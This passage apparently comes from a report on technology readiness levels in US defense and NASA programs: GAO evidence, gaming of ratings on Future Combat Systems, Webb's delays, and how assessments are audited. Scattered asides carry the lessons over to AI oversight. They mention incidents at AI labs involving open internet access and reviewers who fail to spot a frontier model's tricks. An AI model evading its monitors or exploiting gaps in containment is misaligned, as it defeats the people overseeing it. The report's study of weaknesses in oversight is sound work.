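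A readiness assessment depends heavily on which technologies a program identifies as critical, because only those are rated. GAO found that 11 programs had started on a fast-track route since 2018 without identifying any critical technologies. The Army identified the critical technologies for its XM30 combat vehicle seven years after putting the program on that route, and then judged several of them immature.

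Programs need a higher readiness level as they commit more money. In 1999, the Air Force Research Laboratory considered level 6 an acceptable risk for starting a weapon program, and level 7 for entering engineering and manufacturing development, the later phase when most of the detailed product work happens. Most of the leading companies that GAO studied wanted level 8 before putting a technology into a product. They accepted level 6 for spacecraft because it is hard to test a technology in space before launch.

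One slow component can delay a whole system. Modernizing a US nuclear weapon typically involves 30 to 50 major components, and Metcalf and colleagues explain that the program can't complete its first production unit until every component has reached level 8.

If a technology falls short, managers can wait for it, relax the requirements so that an older technology will do, or go ahead and try to finish inventing it while they design the product around it. The Navy relaxed its requirements for the Virginia class submarine after a new rubber-based system for ejecting torpedoes failed its endurance tests. It accepted slightly more weight and cost and used the system from an earlier submarine.

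The program manager for the Army's Comanche helicopter worried that its sensors and electronics would not be ready in time and asked to trade away some requirements. The officials in charge of the requirements thought he was too cautious and refused. A low readiness rating would have helped him little, because he had no power to act on it.

Defense staff who had used the required levels told GAO that a program can sometimes accept a lower rating if its schedule leaves enough time to catch up, and should sometimes insist on a higher one if the whole product depends on a single technology. This flexibility seems sensible, although an impatient manager could also use it to argue for a lower rating.

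### The 1999 study

Much of the confidence in TRLs comes from a 1999 GAO report. It covered 23 technologies, 19 from five weapon programs and four from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. GAO asked the managers of each technology what level it had reached when it entered a product's design. The answers ranged from 2 to 9. An acoustic sensor for finding tanks was at level 2 and existed only in paper studies when the Army launched the program. A submarine periscope that the Navy had already tried at sea was at level 9.

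GAO had cost and schedule results for four products, which between them used 13 of the technologies.

| Product | Levels at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank munition | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8, 8 | None | None |

Three weapon programs had not been in development long enough to give firm results. The Virginia class submarine and the Marine Corps' new amphibious vehicle, whose key technologies had reached at least level 6, were within 15% of their cost and schedule estimates. The Airborne Laser, which had started with much less mature technology, still needed serious technical work. Ford's night vision system never went into a product, so it had no result.

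GAO concluded that a program rarely finishes on time and within budget if it starts before its key technologies are mature enough. The table shows a striking pattern, but in only four products. Both products that overran were military, and the other two were commercial, so the table alone can't separate the effect of maturity from other differences between the US Army and a car company. GAO describes several of these differences. For example, weapon programs compete for money by promising unusual performance, and a manager who admits to needing another year may lose the funding for the next phase.

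GAO also didn't choose its cases at random. It picked companies known for developing advanced products quickly, and a mix of weapon programs that had and hadn't run into trouble. Cases chosen this way are reasonable for learning how good managers work, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often immature technology leads to an overrun. Immature technology also wasn't the Comanche's only problem. GAO adds in a note that changes to the program's scope, funding and pace also raised its cost and delayed it.

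Then there is the timing of the ratings. Managers assigned them in retrospect, when they already knew how things had gone. A manager whose program has doubled in cost may well remember the technology as shakier than it seemed at the time. If someone now asked OpenAI's managers how ready their on-call staff had been on June 27, the answer would probably be "not very", and that rating would appear to have predicted the Hugging Face attack perfectly. A rating has to exist before the result in order to count as a forecast. (Ratings made in advance have the opposite problem, because a manager who wants to get through a gate has a reason to rate high.)

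### Later figures from GAO

GAO went on to assess weapon programs every year, which gave it more cases. In 2007, it reported that costs had risen by 32.3% in programs that began development with immature technologies and by 2.6% in those that began with mature ones. Only 16% of the programs had fully mature technologies at the start, however, so the 2.6% comes from a small group, and a large overrun in one program could have changed it a lot.

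GAO ran a more formal test in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2018), which examined 15 programs in production and eight practices that GAO recommends. Three of the practices were associated with significantly lower cost and schedule growth. One of the three was showing, before development starts, that every critical technology works in a relevant environment in nearly its final form, which is roughly level 6. The 2019 assessment extended the analysis to 17 programs and identified the same three practices.

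GAO reasonably called this analysis exploratory. Even if none of the eight practices made any difference, and the tests were independent, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one practice would look significant at the usual 5% threshold. Three of the eight looked significant, which is more than chance would normally produce, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one of them.

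The next year's results support this. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) identifies three significant practices, and technology maturity is not among them. The summary doesn't explain why. The list instead includes testing an integrated prototype of the whole system by the critical design review. Schedules later slipped by 13.3% in programs that had done such a test and by 43.2% in the others.

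This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the maturity of individual technologies, but it fits the idea behind the scale quite well. An integrated prototype is a realistic test of how all the parts work together, which TRLs have always assessed poorly. Metcalf and colleagues warn that the levels do not cover whether components will work with one another, and they list other risks that the levels omit, including supply problems, changing requirements and staff shortages. The same kind of weakness would be serious in a scale for overseers, given how badly handovers went at OpenAI.

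### Schedule slippage at NASA

The most detailed numbers come from Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*. Their data on 28 NASA programs included each program's technology readiness at the start, how long its managers expected it to take and how long it took. They measured slippage as the extra time divided by the original estimate, so a program that was expected to take four years but took six had slipped by 50%.

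Average slippage fell at every step up the scale. It was 78% for programs that started at level 4, 57% at level 5, 20% at level 6, 19% at level 7 and 7% at level 8. The big drop is between levels 5 and 6, which is where GAO and the Air Force had been telling programs to put the gate. Dubos and colleagues fitted a curve to the averages:

average slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

On this curve, each additional level cuts the expected slippage by about 43%. The curve accounts for 94% of the variation among five averages, each from about six programs, so the 94% is very little evidence of how well a rating predicts the delay of any single program.

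Readiness levels predict delays much less precisely for single programs. At every level, including 4 and 5, at least one program finished almost exactly on time. This surprised Dubos and colleagues, who suspected that the managers of the punctual low-level programs had planned plenty of spare time, though the data couldn't confirm it. The worst delays do shrink as the level rises. A second curve, which the researchers fitted to the worst program at each level, falls from a slip of roughly 210% at level 4 to about 20% at level 8. A program with a low rating may therefore finish on time, but its planned date is unreliable.

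The ratings were also fairly coarse, because each program's level was an average across its components, weighted by cost and rounded down, so that 4.62 became 4. A cheap component could have been much less mature than the rest and barely affected the average. Rating the same spacecraft by its least mature critical technology could easily give a different level.

Dubos and colleagues suggest using the levels to set a margin for delay. If slippage follows a normal distribution, which they assume and can't test with so few programs, a program starting at level 6 needs to add 43% to its schedule to have an 80% chance of finishing in time. A five-year schedule would grow to a little over seven years. This may be a better use of such uncertain numbers than a strict cutoff that allows programs to proceed at level 6 but not at level 5.

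### Would waiting have helped?

Easier programs may both have more mature technologies and be more likely to stay on schedule. GAO's 2026 report appears to contain an example. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the fast-track route with immature technologies, and two of those, both working on hypersonic weapons, have since delayed their move to the next stage by at least a year. GAO contrasts such programs with the F-15EX fighter, which started with its critical technologies at level 7 or above and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is an updated version of an aircraft that has been flying since the 1970s, so it was very likely easier to build than a hypersonic missile, whatever levels its parts were assigned.

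If high ratings mostly pick out easy programs, that hardly matters to a forecaster, who can still use them to predict which programs will finish on time. It matters much more for a gate, which is meant to change the result, because making a hard program wait does not make it easy.

Part of the benefit may also come from when delays start to be counted. Hughes had demonstrated its new solar cells on the ground by 1985, then kept them in the laboratory for years until it was satisfied that the materials and manufacturing equipment were ready. Ford's voice controls took more than ten years to mature. Neither product slipped after its launch, but the years before launch don't count as slippage. GAO responds that delays cost much less at that stage, when a small team is working in a laboratory and no large engineering workforce is waiting for it. It cites an estimate by industry experts that solving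 a problem before product development saves ten times as much as solving it afterwards. The estimate is plausible, but GAO does not give the data behind it.

The Marine Corps and the Navy postponed the launch of their amphibious vehicle program from 1991 to 1995 so that researchers could bring the engine to level 6. The program later became the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, and by 2005 its cost per vehicle had risen by 21%. GAO's *Assessments of Selected Major Weapon Programs* (2005) lists it among the seven programs that had lost the most buying power, but its cost increase was well below the average of 40% across 25 programs. Waiting may have made the overrun smaller, though it didn't prevent one.

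Perhaps the fairest comparison is between parts of the Comanche helicopter, since the Army developed them in the same program and under the same budget changes. The rotor and engine started at level 5, and GAO found that they caused fewer difficulties and added little to the overruns. The infrared sensor and the integrated electronics started at level 3. About ten years later neither had passed level 5, and their problems had contributed to the helicopter's rising cost and delays. The least mature parts may have been the hardest to build, and the ratings were still retrospective. But differences between an army and a car company can't explain this result, which is consistent with the NASA figures.

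## How have readiness scales been misapplied and gamed in defense and space programs?

Even a scale that predicts delays fairly well can do harm when the people using it are careless or have a stake in the result. They misapply it when they use it to answer a question it doesn't address, such as whether a weapon is worth building. They game it when they shape a rating, or the list of things to rate, so that a project will pass. An open waiver lets a project through a gate even though everyone involved knows it has fallen short.

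Auditors have documented many cases of misapplied readiness scales, and some in which officials openly passed programs that fell short. They have documented much less gaming. They often found that a rating was too high or a list of critical technologies too short, but they seldom established why, and the paperwork can look the same whether the people submitting it were sincerely optimistic or cheating.

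### Future Combat Systems passes its gate

Future Combat Systems was the most ambitious acquisition program the Army had ever planned. It would equip a brigade with new armored vehicles, drones, robots and sensors, linked by a wireless network. The vehicles had to be light enough to fly in a C-130 transport plane, so they could not carry heavy armor, and their crews would rely mainly on finding the enemy first. If the network failed, the crews would lose the information that was supposed to protect them.

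The Army's Future Combat Systems program reached its main decision point, the start of full development, in May 2003, when defense policy preferred technologies to be at readiness level 7. RAND's *Lessons from the Army’s Future Combat Systems Program* (2012) recounts that only seven of the 31 critical technologies had reached even level 6. The Pentagon's research office concurred "with caution" and asked for detailed plans to reduce the risk in the other 24, and the Army went ahead with development.

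Officials approved the program even though they could see that more than three quarters of its technologies were immature, so nobody had to inflate a rating. In 2006, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* described Army leaders as starting early partly to change the Army's culture, and as believing that they could manage the risks. Congress has since required level 6 by law at this gate, although the department can waive the requirement where it would hinder critical national security objectives.

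A program that starts with immature technologies can still avoid disaster. A 2006 assessment found that all four technologies the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft program had listed as critical in 2004 were immature. The program had named a mature backup for each, and it changed its plans for all four. The contract still grew by $1.2 billion, and GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) acknowledges that nobody could predict what keeping the original technologies would have cost. But the P-8A's managers had a plan in case a technology failed, while the Army had made its whole design depend on the network and had no comparable backup.

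### Six years of ratings

The table gives the Army's ratings from GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009). GAO's count for 2003 is higher than RAND's because the Army later split the original list into smaller items.

| Date | Level 7 or above | Level 6 | Level 5 or below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | 0 | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| August 2006 | 1 | 34 | 11 | 46 |
| July 2007 | 2 | 30 | 12 | 44 |
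| January 2009 | 3 | 37 | 4 | 44 |

By the Army's figures, the share of technologies at level 6 or above rose from 19% to 91%. The program did recover to some extent from a bad start, but how mature its technologies appeared depended heavily on the pass mark. In July 2007, 32 of the 44 technologies met the Army's standard of level 6, but only two met level 7, the standard GAO prefers. GAO therefore reported in 2008, from the same ratings, that 42 of the 44 were immature. By then the program was halfway through its development schedule and had spent about $12 billion.

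Some of the level 6 ratings were also provisional. As of January 2009, independent reviewers had not yet validated 13 of them. Reviewers had downgraded one technology, the guidance for a munition, in 2007. In 2008 they suggested that the Army find more evidence for three others, all of which belonged to the network.

A rating can also be accurate but apply to the wrong version of a technology. The Army was developing the vehicles' armor in four phases. Armor from the first phase had recently reached level 6, but the Army planned to use it only on prototypes. The armor for the first production vehicles was not due to reach level 6 until 2012, and the final version not until 2014. Someone who read "armor, level 6" in a summary might reasonably have thought that the armor meant to protect soldiers was nearly ready.

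The Army's active protection system was supposed to shoot down incoming rockets before they hit a vehicle, and its original requirements included defeating long-range antitank missiles. The Army put off demonstrating that ability until 2011 or 2012, and similarly declared the system at level 6 after testing it against shorter-range threats in late 2008. The deferral may have been sensible engineering, but the level 6 rating was based on an easier task than the original requirements set.

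Army generals disputed GAO's findings, according to DefenceTalk's *GAO Report Mischaracterizes Army Efforts on FCS* (2009). The Department of Defense, however, agreed with GAO's recommendations.

### Was the Army gaming the ratings?

The strongest reason for suspicion is that the Army's list of rated technologies shrank from 52 in 2003, by GAO's count, to 44 in 2009. If the missing eight had stayed on the list and made no progress, 77% of the technologies would have been at level 6 or above in 2009, instead of 91%.

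There are innocent explanations, though. RAND describes how staff first split the 31 technologies into 55 to manage the risks better, then removed ten at a series of meetings between 2005 and 2007. They also came to count two of the others as one. Some of the ten had proved too heavy, too expensive or needed too much power, while others no longer affected any key requirement. RAND considers such changes normal in a program with so many new technologies, since engineers learn what matters only as they go along.

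The figures don't look much like the result of cheating. Between August 2006 and July 2007, the list shrank by two technologies, but the number at level 6 or above fell by three and the number below level 6 rose by one. Deleting technologies below level 6 to improve the score would tend to make that last number fall.

RAND does document tempting incentives in the program, which Boeing managed with the Army. Boeing earned performance fees for completing program events such as design reviews, and government staff had to judge whether an event was complete. Another fee depended on keeping the estimated cost of equipping a brigade below a series of falling targets, with no penalty if the brigade later cost more. RAND expected that even people acting in good faith would produce estimates that met the targets, because a complicated estimate contains many assumptions and staff naturally recheck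 the ones that make the total too high.

Ratings can drift upward without anyone lying. The most realistic account seems to be that reviewers send back low ratings with questions and accept high ones without any, so after a few rounds most of the remaining errors overstate readiness.

The vehicles' weight limit is probably the clearest case of meeting a standard by changing what it applied to. The Army never officially dropped its requirement that the vehicles fit in a C-130. As the designs grew heavier, it kept a limit of 19 tons for a stripped-down transport configuration and let the weight of the full fighting vehicle rise. It also relaxed the rules on how a vehicle would get from one configuration to the other, which undermined the point of flying it in ready to fight. RAND doesn't call this gaming, and the Army made the changes through its own requirements process. But anyone who checked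 only the official limit would have missed a large increase in weight.

### What the program cost

A restructuring in 2004 added four years to the schedule of the Army's Future Combat Systems program. By 2009 the Army had spent about 60% of the development money, with the most expensive work still to come, and estimated that the whole program would cost $159 billion. The Pentagon canceled it that year, though some parts continued as separate programs. GAO told Congress in 2011 that most of the first batch of equipment had shown little or no military utility in later tests.

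Immature technology was only part of the problem. The Army designed the brigade mainly for conventional battles against other states, but during the program it was fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan who used roadside bombs. Even if all 44 technologies had reached level 9, the working system would have been designed for a different kind of war. Readiness levels rate whether something works, so using them to judge whether it is still worth having is a misapplication, even when every rating is correct.

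### Webb's human errors

NASA's James Webb Space Telescope had a different kind of trouble. Its builders developed much of the difficult technology early. In 2018, an independent review board praised "important precursor technology developments" that had made some very complex components possible, and found no performance problems in extensive testing of the telescope and its instruments.

The project still ran years late. SpacePolicyOnline's *Much-Delayed James Webb Space Telescope Gets Delayed Yet Again* reports that a 2010 review mainly blamed NASA's management. NASA then made a new plan and assured Congress in 2011 that development would cost no more than $8 billion, with a launch in October 2018. Congress wrote the $8 billion into law as a cap. The Space Review lists three delays in nine months that pushed the launch to March 30, 2021.

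The board's chair, Tom Young, put the total delay at 29 months and its cost at $1 billion. Spaceflight Now's *Webb’s launch delayed to 2021* reports the five causes he gave: mistakes by people, hidden flaws in the hardware, too little experience with parts like the sunshield, too much optimism and the sheer complexity of the telescope. Human errors accounted for about $600 million of the cost, according to Popular Science's *Blame loose screws and ‘excessive optimism’ for the latest delay*. (NASA's own figures are a little lower. Los Angeles Times' *If NASA can overcome human error and other problems, its James Webb* (2018) reports that the latest delay added roughly $837 million and brought development to $8.8 billion.)

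Mistakes in assembling and testing hardware, made after most of the inventing was done, caused 60% of the extra cost. Two review panels had thought a 2020 launch was feasible until an acoustic test, which shakes a spacecraft with launch-like noise, went wrong. The board warned that on a machine this intricate, a very small error could delay the project by months and add tens of millions of dollars to its cost.

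Readiness levels don't cover whether a technician fastens a screw properly. This isn't a defect in the scale, because GAO tells users that a readiness assessment doesn't measure a program's ability to meet its cost and schedule goals. Concluding from Webb's mature technologies that the telescope would be ready on time would misapply the scale. There is no sign that NASA explicitly reasoned this way, but the board thought the schedule was too optimistic, and good news about the technology may have contributed to that optimism.

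The board's remedies were mostly about people. It asked the main contractor, Northrop Grumman, to improve its processes, training, personnel certification, individual accountability and inspections. The company stopped work, rewrote its procedures for the propulsion system and began to reward workers who said "stop". In its reply, NASA (2018) promised that anyone performing a critical operation would need formal training, certification and previous success at the task.

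Those are readiness requirements for people, though NASA didn't call them that, and it adopted them after the errors had happened. Webb finally launched on December 25, 2021, and works very well. That is encouraging, but we can't tell how much the new requirements helped, since the extra time and scrutiny might have been enough.

### Leaving a technology off the list

Because assessors rate only the technologies on the critical list, a short list can make a program look more mature than it is. In 2015 the Navy assessed the technologies for its Columbia class submarines, 12 boats that it expected to cost $126 billion. Two years later, GAO found that the Navy had left out several critical technologies. The submarine's electric power system, reactor, missile compartment and propulsor, the device that drives it through the water, needed further development and testing.

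GAO said the Navy had defined "critical" too narrowly and so understated the risk. The definition left out large parts of the submarine's propulsion, which is hard to justify. GAO didn't accuse the Navy of doing this to get the program past Congress. Whatever the Navy's reason, members of Congress were committing more and more money without a full picture of what might go wrong.

If a program lists every technology as critical, engineers may spend their time documenting ones that were never in doubt and neglect the few that need intensive work. GAO still considers this less dangerous than leaving critical technologies off the list, which it says can prove "disastrous".

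An AI company could easily make the Navy's mistake with its overseers. It might rate the people who review flagged transcripts, because their work is obviously oversight, but leave out whoever sets up the network for an evaluation. Under such a rating, Anthropic's overseers might have looked ready in April 2026, even though the test machines they were responsible for had an open connection to the internet.

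### Choosing an easy test

Levels 5 and 6 require a test in a relevant environment, so someone has to decide which stresses of real use to include. GAO's experts reported that organizations often define "simulated", "relevant" and "operational" differently. The draft of GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2016) described assessment results as "variable and subjective" because engineers, scientists and program managers all see readiness differently. The final version says only that results can be variable.

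The Army's network shows how much can depend on this choice. The Army had tested it with 30 radios, but a full brigade might need as many as 5,000. The network has no fixed towers, so the radios relay one another's traffic, and performance falls as more of them join. Thirty radios may pass messages quickly and reliably, but testing so few leaves out the most likely cause of failure, which is the number of radios in a full brigade.

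It is reasonable for the Army to start with a small test, since nobody can borrow 5,000 prototype radios. But that constraint doesn't make the small test representative.

Software makes the judgment harder. GAO admits that people have not always understood what software has to demonstrate at each level. Its list of what a test environment for information technology should include covers the expected attackers and their methods, as well as ordinary conditions such as data formats and network speed. A program's managers could reproduce the ordinary conditions, leave out the attackers, and sincerely believe they had tested their software realistically.

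### Carrying over an old rating

Engineers call a technology "heritage" if it has already worked in an earlier system. Reusing heritage technology is often wise, and it would be wasteful to make a program prove again that an ordinary pump works. But a part's old rating doesn't show how it will perform in a different job, where it may have to fit a smaller space, survive more heat or be made on a different production line.

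The Army began developing the Crusader, a self-propelled artillery system, in 1994. GAO found in 2002 that the Army had overestimated the maturity of the system's technologies and failed to identify all the critical ones. Defense officials thought one reason was the Army's long experience with some of these technologies, which had led the people who knew them best to stop seeing them as risks.

Ratings can also go out of date within a single program. The experts GAO consulted thought a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on how quickly the technology is changing. Sometimes a rating falls because engineers have examined the technology more closely. The weather satellite program NPOESS started with only one of its 14 critical technologies mature, and the contractor's further testing then showed that one technology was less mature than people had believed.

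The UK AI Security Institute made a similar mistake without a formal scale when it relied on an old judgment about internet access before its July 2026 incident. Frontier models change so quickly that a rating of their overseers would probably be out of date well before six months. A reviewer who could reliably spot one model's tricks in January may be looking for the wrong things by June.

### Rating the parts and forgetting the whole

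Army engineers on Future Combat Systems argued that anything beyond level 6 was system integration, not technology development. The argument has some merit, because a program has to draw a line somewhere between inventing a component and fitting it into a vehicle. But leading commercial firms draw it later, and count adapting a technology to the available space, weight and power as part of developing it. By drawing the line at level 6, the Army could call its technologies ready and postpone integration to the second half of development, where it would compete for money with the tests meant to show that the whole system worked.

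The pieces depended tightly on one another. In 2007, for example, the Army cut a type of drone called Class II to save money. RAND explains that Class II was supposed to mark targets for some of the brigade's munitions, so a smaller drone had to take over that job. The smaller drone then needed more fuel, which made it heavier for the soldier carrying it. A mine-clearing robot had also relied on Class II to fly ahead and look for mines. Without it, the robot could travel at only six kilometers per hour while scanning. Both the smaller drone and the robot now had harder jobs than their designers had planned for, even though neither had become less mature.

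The brigade also depended on radios from a separate program. Army officials told GAO that, even with extra money and complete success, the radios and related network equipment would not fully meet the brigade's needs until about 2017 or 2018. The Pentagon eventually canceled one of the most important radios. Perfect ratings of the Army's own technologies would not have revealed these problems with the radios.

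Congress saw the danger and required a review in 2009 to decide whether demonstrations, rather than simulations, had shown that the concept worked. The Pentagon's acquisition board then wrote its own criteria, which called for some early prototypes, certain individual capabilities and a few completed events. None of the criteria required anyone to show that the concept as a whole would work, so a program could have met them all and still left Congress's main question unanswered.

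### Why the levels can't be averaged

In 2006, engineers at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed an apparent solution. They would also rate each connection between parts, using an integration readiness level that runs from 1 to 9 like the technology scale, and use a formula to combine both sets of ratings into one system readiness level.

Readiness levels are ranks, and nothing in their definitions makes the steps between them equal. The NASA spacecraft data suggest that they aren't. Average delays were 37 percentage points lower for programs that started at level 6 than for those that started at level 5, but only one point lower at level 7 than at level 6.

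Averaging readiness levels treats every step as the same size. A system with two essential parts at level 6 has the same average as one with essential parts at levels 4 and 8. But the second system can't work until engineers finish the level 4 part, which so far exists only on a laboratory bench, and the other part's maturity doesn't speed that up.

GAO rates a group of technologies by its lowest-rated member, which would give the second system a 4. This is mathematically sound because it uses only the order of the levels. But it loses information, since a system with one part at level 4 gets the same rating as a system with twenty such parts. It also gives a manager a strong reason to leave the worst part off the list.

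Multiplication makes things worse. In a common version of the system readiness formula, engineers first divide every level by 9. For each part, they multiply the rating of every part it connects to by the rating of the connection, treat the part as perfectly connected to itself, and take the average. They then average the results for all the parts. For a system with two parts at technology levels A and B, joined by one connection at integration level C, this simplifies to:

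system score = ¼ × (A/9 + B/9) × (1 + C/9)

Two finished parts, each at level 9, whose connection is at level 1 because engineers have only just identified it, get a score of ¼ × 2 × 10/9 = 5/9, or about 0.56. Two prototypes at level 6 with a connection at level 6 get the same score, because ¼ × 12/9 × 15/9 is also 5/9.

The formula gives the same score to the first system, which consists of two proven products that nobody has tried to join together, and the second, a prototype that already works as a unit to some degree. A manager would want to know which one they had but couldn't tell from the score.

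Even the tie depends on level numbers that somebody chose for convenience. Ranks keep their meaning as long as they stay in order, so the sixth level could just as legitimately be called "6.5". The second system would then score about 0.62 and rank above the first. If the sixth level were called "5.5", the second system would score about 0.49 and rank below the first, even though the hardware is the same in each case.

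Defenders of the method reasonably reply that engineers need some view of the whole system, and that ratings of separate technologies show little about how they fit together. Much of this defense appears in GAO's guide. The method makes engineers list and rate every connection, which might have exposed the Army's dependence on unfinished radios much earlier. Its developers recommend repeating the assessment throughout a project to find problem areas, and they have built statistical models to check the ratings that go into the formula. GAO reports that several development programs have used the method successfully, although it has a much shorter record than ordinary technology assessments.

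Most of this supports the list of connections rather than the formula. Better checks on the inputs don't help if the arithmetic is meaningless, because even perfectly accurate ratings can produce the misleading tie above. The score is more defensible as a rough way to track one system over time, since raising any single rating always raises the score. But it can't justify comparing different systems or letting a project proceed once its score reaches 0.7.

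The upper technology levels require a test in the complete system, but in practice the Army stopped at level 6, before reaching that test. Many engineers doubt that a separate scale is needed, since the requirement already exists.

The same arithmetic problem would affect any scale of overseer readiness. If a company rated its operators 8, its reviewers 4 and its incident responders 9, the average of 7 would look respectable but mean almost nothing, because level 8 is not twice as ready as level 4. Success rates, such as the share of genuine flags that reviewers confirm, count real events, so 80% is twice as high as 40% and the rates can be multiplied along the chain from monitor to responder.

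## How are readiness claims audited?

Somebody has to check a readiness rating, preferably somebody who gains nothing from a high one. GAO's 2020 guide sets out the practices its auditors look for when they judge an agency's ratings. The Department of Defense adopted most of these practices for military programs in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023). Under both guides, the assessors only advise, and other officials decide whether a program goes ahead.

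### An assessment in five steps

Suppose the program manager for the power line detector says it has reached level 6. Under GAO's guide, the manager starts by drafting a plan that states what the assessment is for, who will receive the report, which definitions the assessors will use and what happens if they disagree. GAO recommends a team of three to five experts from outside the program, who might be retired staff or come from laboratories or universities. They sign statements of independence and review the plan. If the schedule is too short for a thorough assessment and nobody will extend it, GAO expects them to disclose that.

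The team then decides which technologies are critical. The manager proposes a list, usually by breaking the product down into its parts, and the team tests it with two sets of questions from GAO. One set is technical, such as whether the technology is new or will work in a new environment. The other is about the program, such as whether a poor understanding of the technology could raise costs. A technology becomes a candidate if it gets at least one yes in each set. The detector's laser may have flown on other aircraft for years, but it is a candidate if it now has to work beside a hot engine and could delay the program by failing there. The team also records why it left other technologies off the list, so that a later auditor can check those decisions.

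Before rating anything, the assessors and the manager agree on what evidence would establish level 6. For hardware, this means laboratory results from a prototype close to the final product in performance, weight and volume. The results should include who ran the tests, how the conditions differed from real use and what went wrong. The assessors interview the test officials and verify that the prototype and the test conditions were acceptable. They can then assign a rating, ask for more evidence or conclude that they cannot give a rating yet.

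GAO also expects tests to be repeated enough times for the results to be statistically significant. A detector that misses one power line in ten would still find 20 in a row about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), so a perfect score in 20 trials is fairly weak evidence that a pilot can trust it with their life.

Some agencies use a calculator, a set of standard questions whose answers produce a readiness level. Supporters like the consistency, while critics worry that assessors will tick boxes instead of thinking. Both have a point, since a calculator helps assessors remember what to ask but can't establish whether the answers are true.

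The team leader writes the report and gives exact references for the evidence. Managers check the facts and respond in writing. An official who disputes a rating must support the objection with evidence, and the decision-maker receives the objection along with the report.

Finally, officials act on the findings. If a technology is immature, they can turn to a backup, write a plan to mature it, or revise the program's risk, cost and schedule estimates. GAO calls it "unacceptable" to discover that a technology is immature and then assume it will mature on schedule.

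GAO reserves the full procedure for major decisions. Between those decisions, it encourages quicker "knowledge-building" assessments, which a project's own staff can do to find problems early. In 2019 the Navy used a fairly rigorous assessment for a new radar-jamming pod. Two contractors built demonstration prototypes and rated their own technology, and an independent Navy team examined those ratings before the Navy decided how to buy the pod.

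### What counts as a good assessment

GAO judges an assessment by four qualities, each of which should leave evidence that an auditor can inspect.

| Quality | What it means | Evidence that would satisfy an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | The assessors understand what the technology must do, where it will work and what it must connect to | The team's qualifications; a list of critical technologies that takes account of novelty, operating conditions and connections to other systems |
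| Objective | The data are trustworthy and the judgments are free from bias | Signed statements of independence; tests that the team has verified; ratings tied to test reports |
| Reliable | Another team could follow the same process | Agreed definitions; written reasons for including or excluding each technology; management's written response |
| Useful | Decision-makers can act on the report in time | A named recipient; an action for each immature technology; delivery before the decision |

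Most of this evidence concerns how the team worked, and a careful team can still be wrong. GAO developed the guide over about seven years with more than 180 experts, and it rests mainly on their agreement and on case studies. Expert agreement and case studies are a good basis for a checklist, but they don't establish how much following every step improves the accuracy of the ratings.

### Who controls an assessment at the Pentagon

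In the Department of Defense's version, the program manager has a hand in almost every stage. The manager chooses the experts, in consultation with the department's research and engineering office and with approval from superiors. The manager also proposes the critical technologies, supplies the evidence and prepares the final report, which must contain the experts' findings and any major dissent. (The guidebook isn't consistent about the report. In a passage adapted from GAO, the team leader drafts it.)

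The manager knows the program best and can get the right documents, so some involvement is unavoidable. GAO also accepts that managers will usually recruit the assessment team. But it mentions anecdotal reports of managers influencing ratings under budget or schedule pressure. A manager who chooses the assessors could do this discreetly by picking people with a reputation for optimism.

Several officials can then disagree with the experts. The manager can object in a covering memorandum, and the acquisition executive of the military service reviews and approves the report. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering gives a separate opinion on whether the technology has worked in a relevant environment. An official called the milestone decision authority makes the final decision, either approving the program's next phase or deferring it until the technology matures.

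For newer major programs, that official is by default the acquisition executive of the service buying the weapon, so the person with the power to refuse works for the organization that wants the program. The Under Secretary's opinion is a useful check but not binding.

The guidebook is not mandatory. In 2009 the Department of Defense required every acquisition program to have a formal assessment by an independent review team at two milestones. Under the 2023 guidance, a program that undergoes a broader independent technical risk assessment doesn't have to produce a separate readiness report, but must still document how mature its critical technologies are. The research and engineering office conducts these broader assessments for one category of major programs, and the services or agencies conduct them for the others.

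### What the law now requires

Congress has weakened the level 6 requirement that it imposed after Future Combat Systems. Until December 2024, a major program could not pass Milestone B, the decision to start full engineering development, unless the decision authority certified that the program's technology had worked in a relevant environment. An official who waived the requirement had to give Congress the reasons in writing. The department's budget documents then had to state prominently that the program had not met the standard.

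The current wording of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the official only to confirm that certain factors "were considered", including demonstration in a relevant environment. Read literally, this allows an official to find that the technology has not worked in such an environment and approve the program anyway. Congress deleted the waiver at the same time, presumably because there was no longer anything to waive. It amended the section again in December 2025 but removed only a factor about the military's requirements council, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs*.

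Some safeguards remain. The official must ensure that there is enough information to justify starting development, and must send Congress a signed record of the decision within 15 days. The official has to explain the decision to Congress only if a defense committee asks. A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Independent technical risk assessments*, still requires an assessment before Milestone B, and before production, that identifies any critical technology not yet proven in a relevant environment, but nobody has to stop the program if the assessment finds one.

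### A buyer raises the bar

A buyer can set a stricter readiness requirement than the law does. The Missile Defense Agency did so for its Next Generation Interceptor, which is meant to destroy long-range missiles aimed at the United States. Inside Defense reports that the agency first required the two competing teams, Lockheed Martin and a Northrop Grumman-Raytheon partnership, to demonstrate their critical technologies at level 5, then raised this to level 6. The change became public through a GAO audit of the agency's work in 2022.

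Moving up one readiness level can require a considerably harder test. For a missile's guidance sensor, the Department of Defense's norm for level 5 is to carry the sensor through the air on an aircraft or missile without launching it. For level 6, engineers fly it on a prototype or substitute missile. An interceptor that works in space may need different tests, but making them more realistic would also take more time and money.

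By June 2024, both teams had made progress on their critical technologies, and the agency still planned to assess how mature those technologies were, according to Defense News' *Next gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky watchdog says* (2024). But the agency had chosen Lockheed Martin that April, nearly a year before the deadline for the competitors' next major design review. It was also buying materials for interceptors whose designs were not yet mature, so a design change could force it to redo work.

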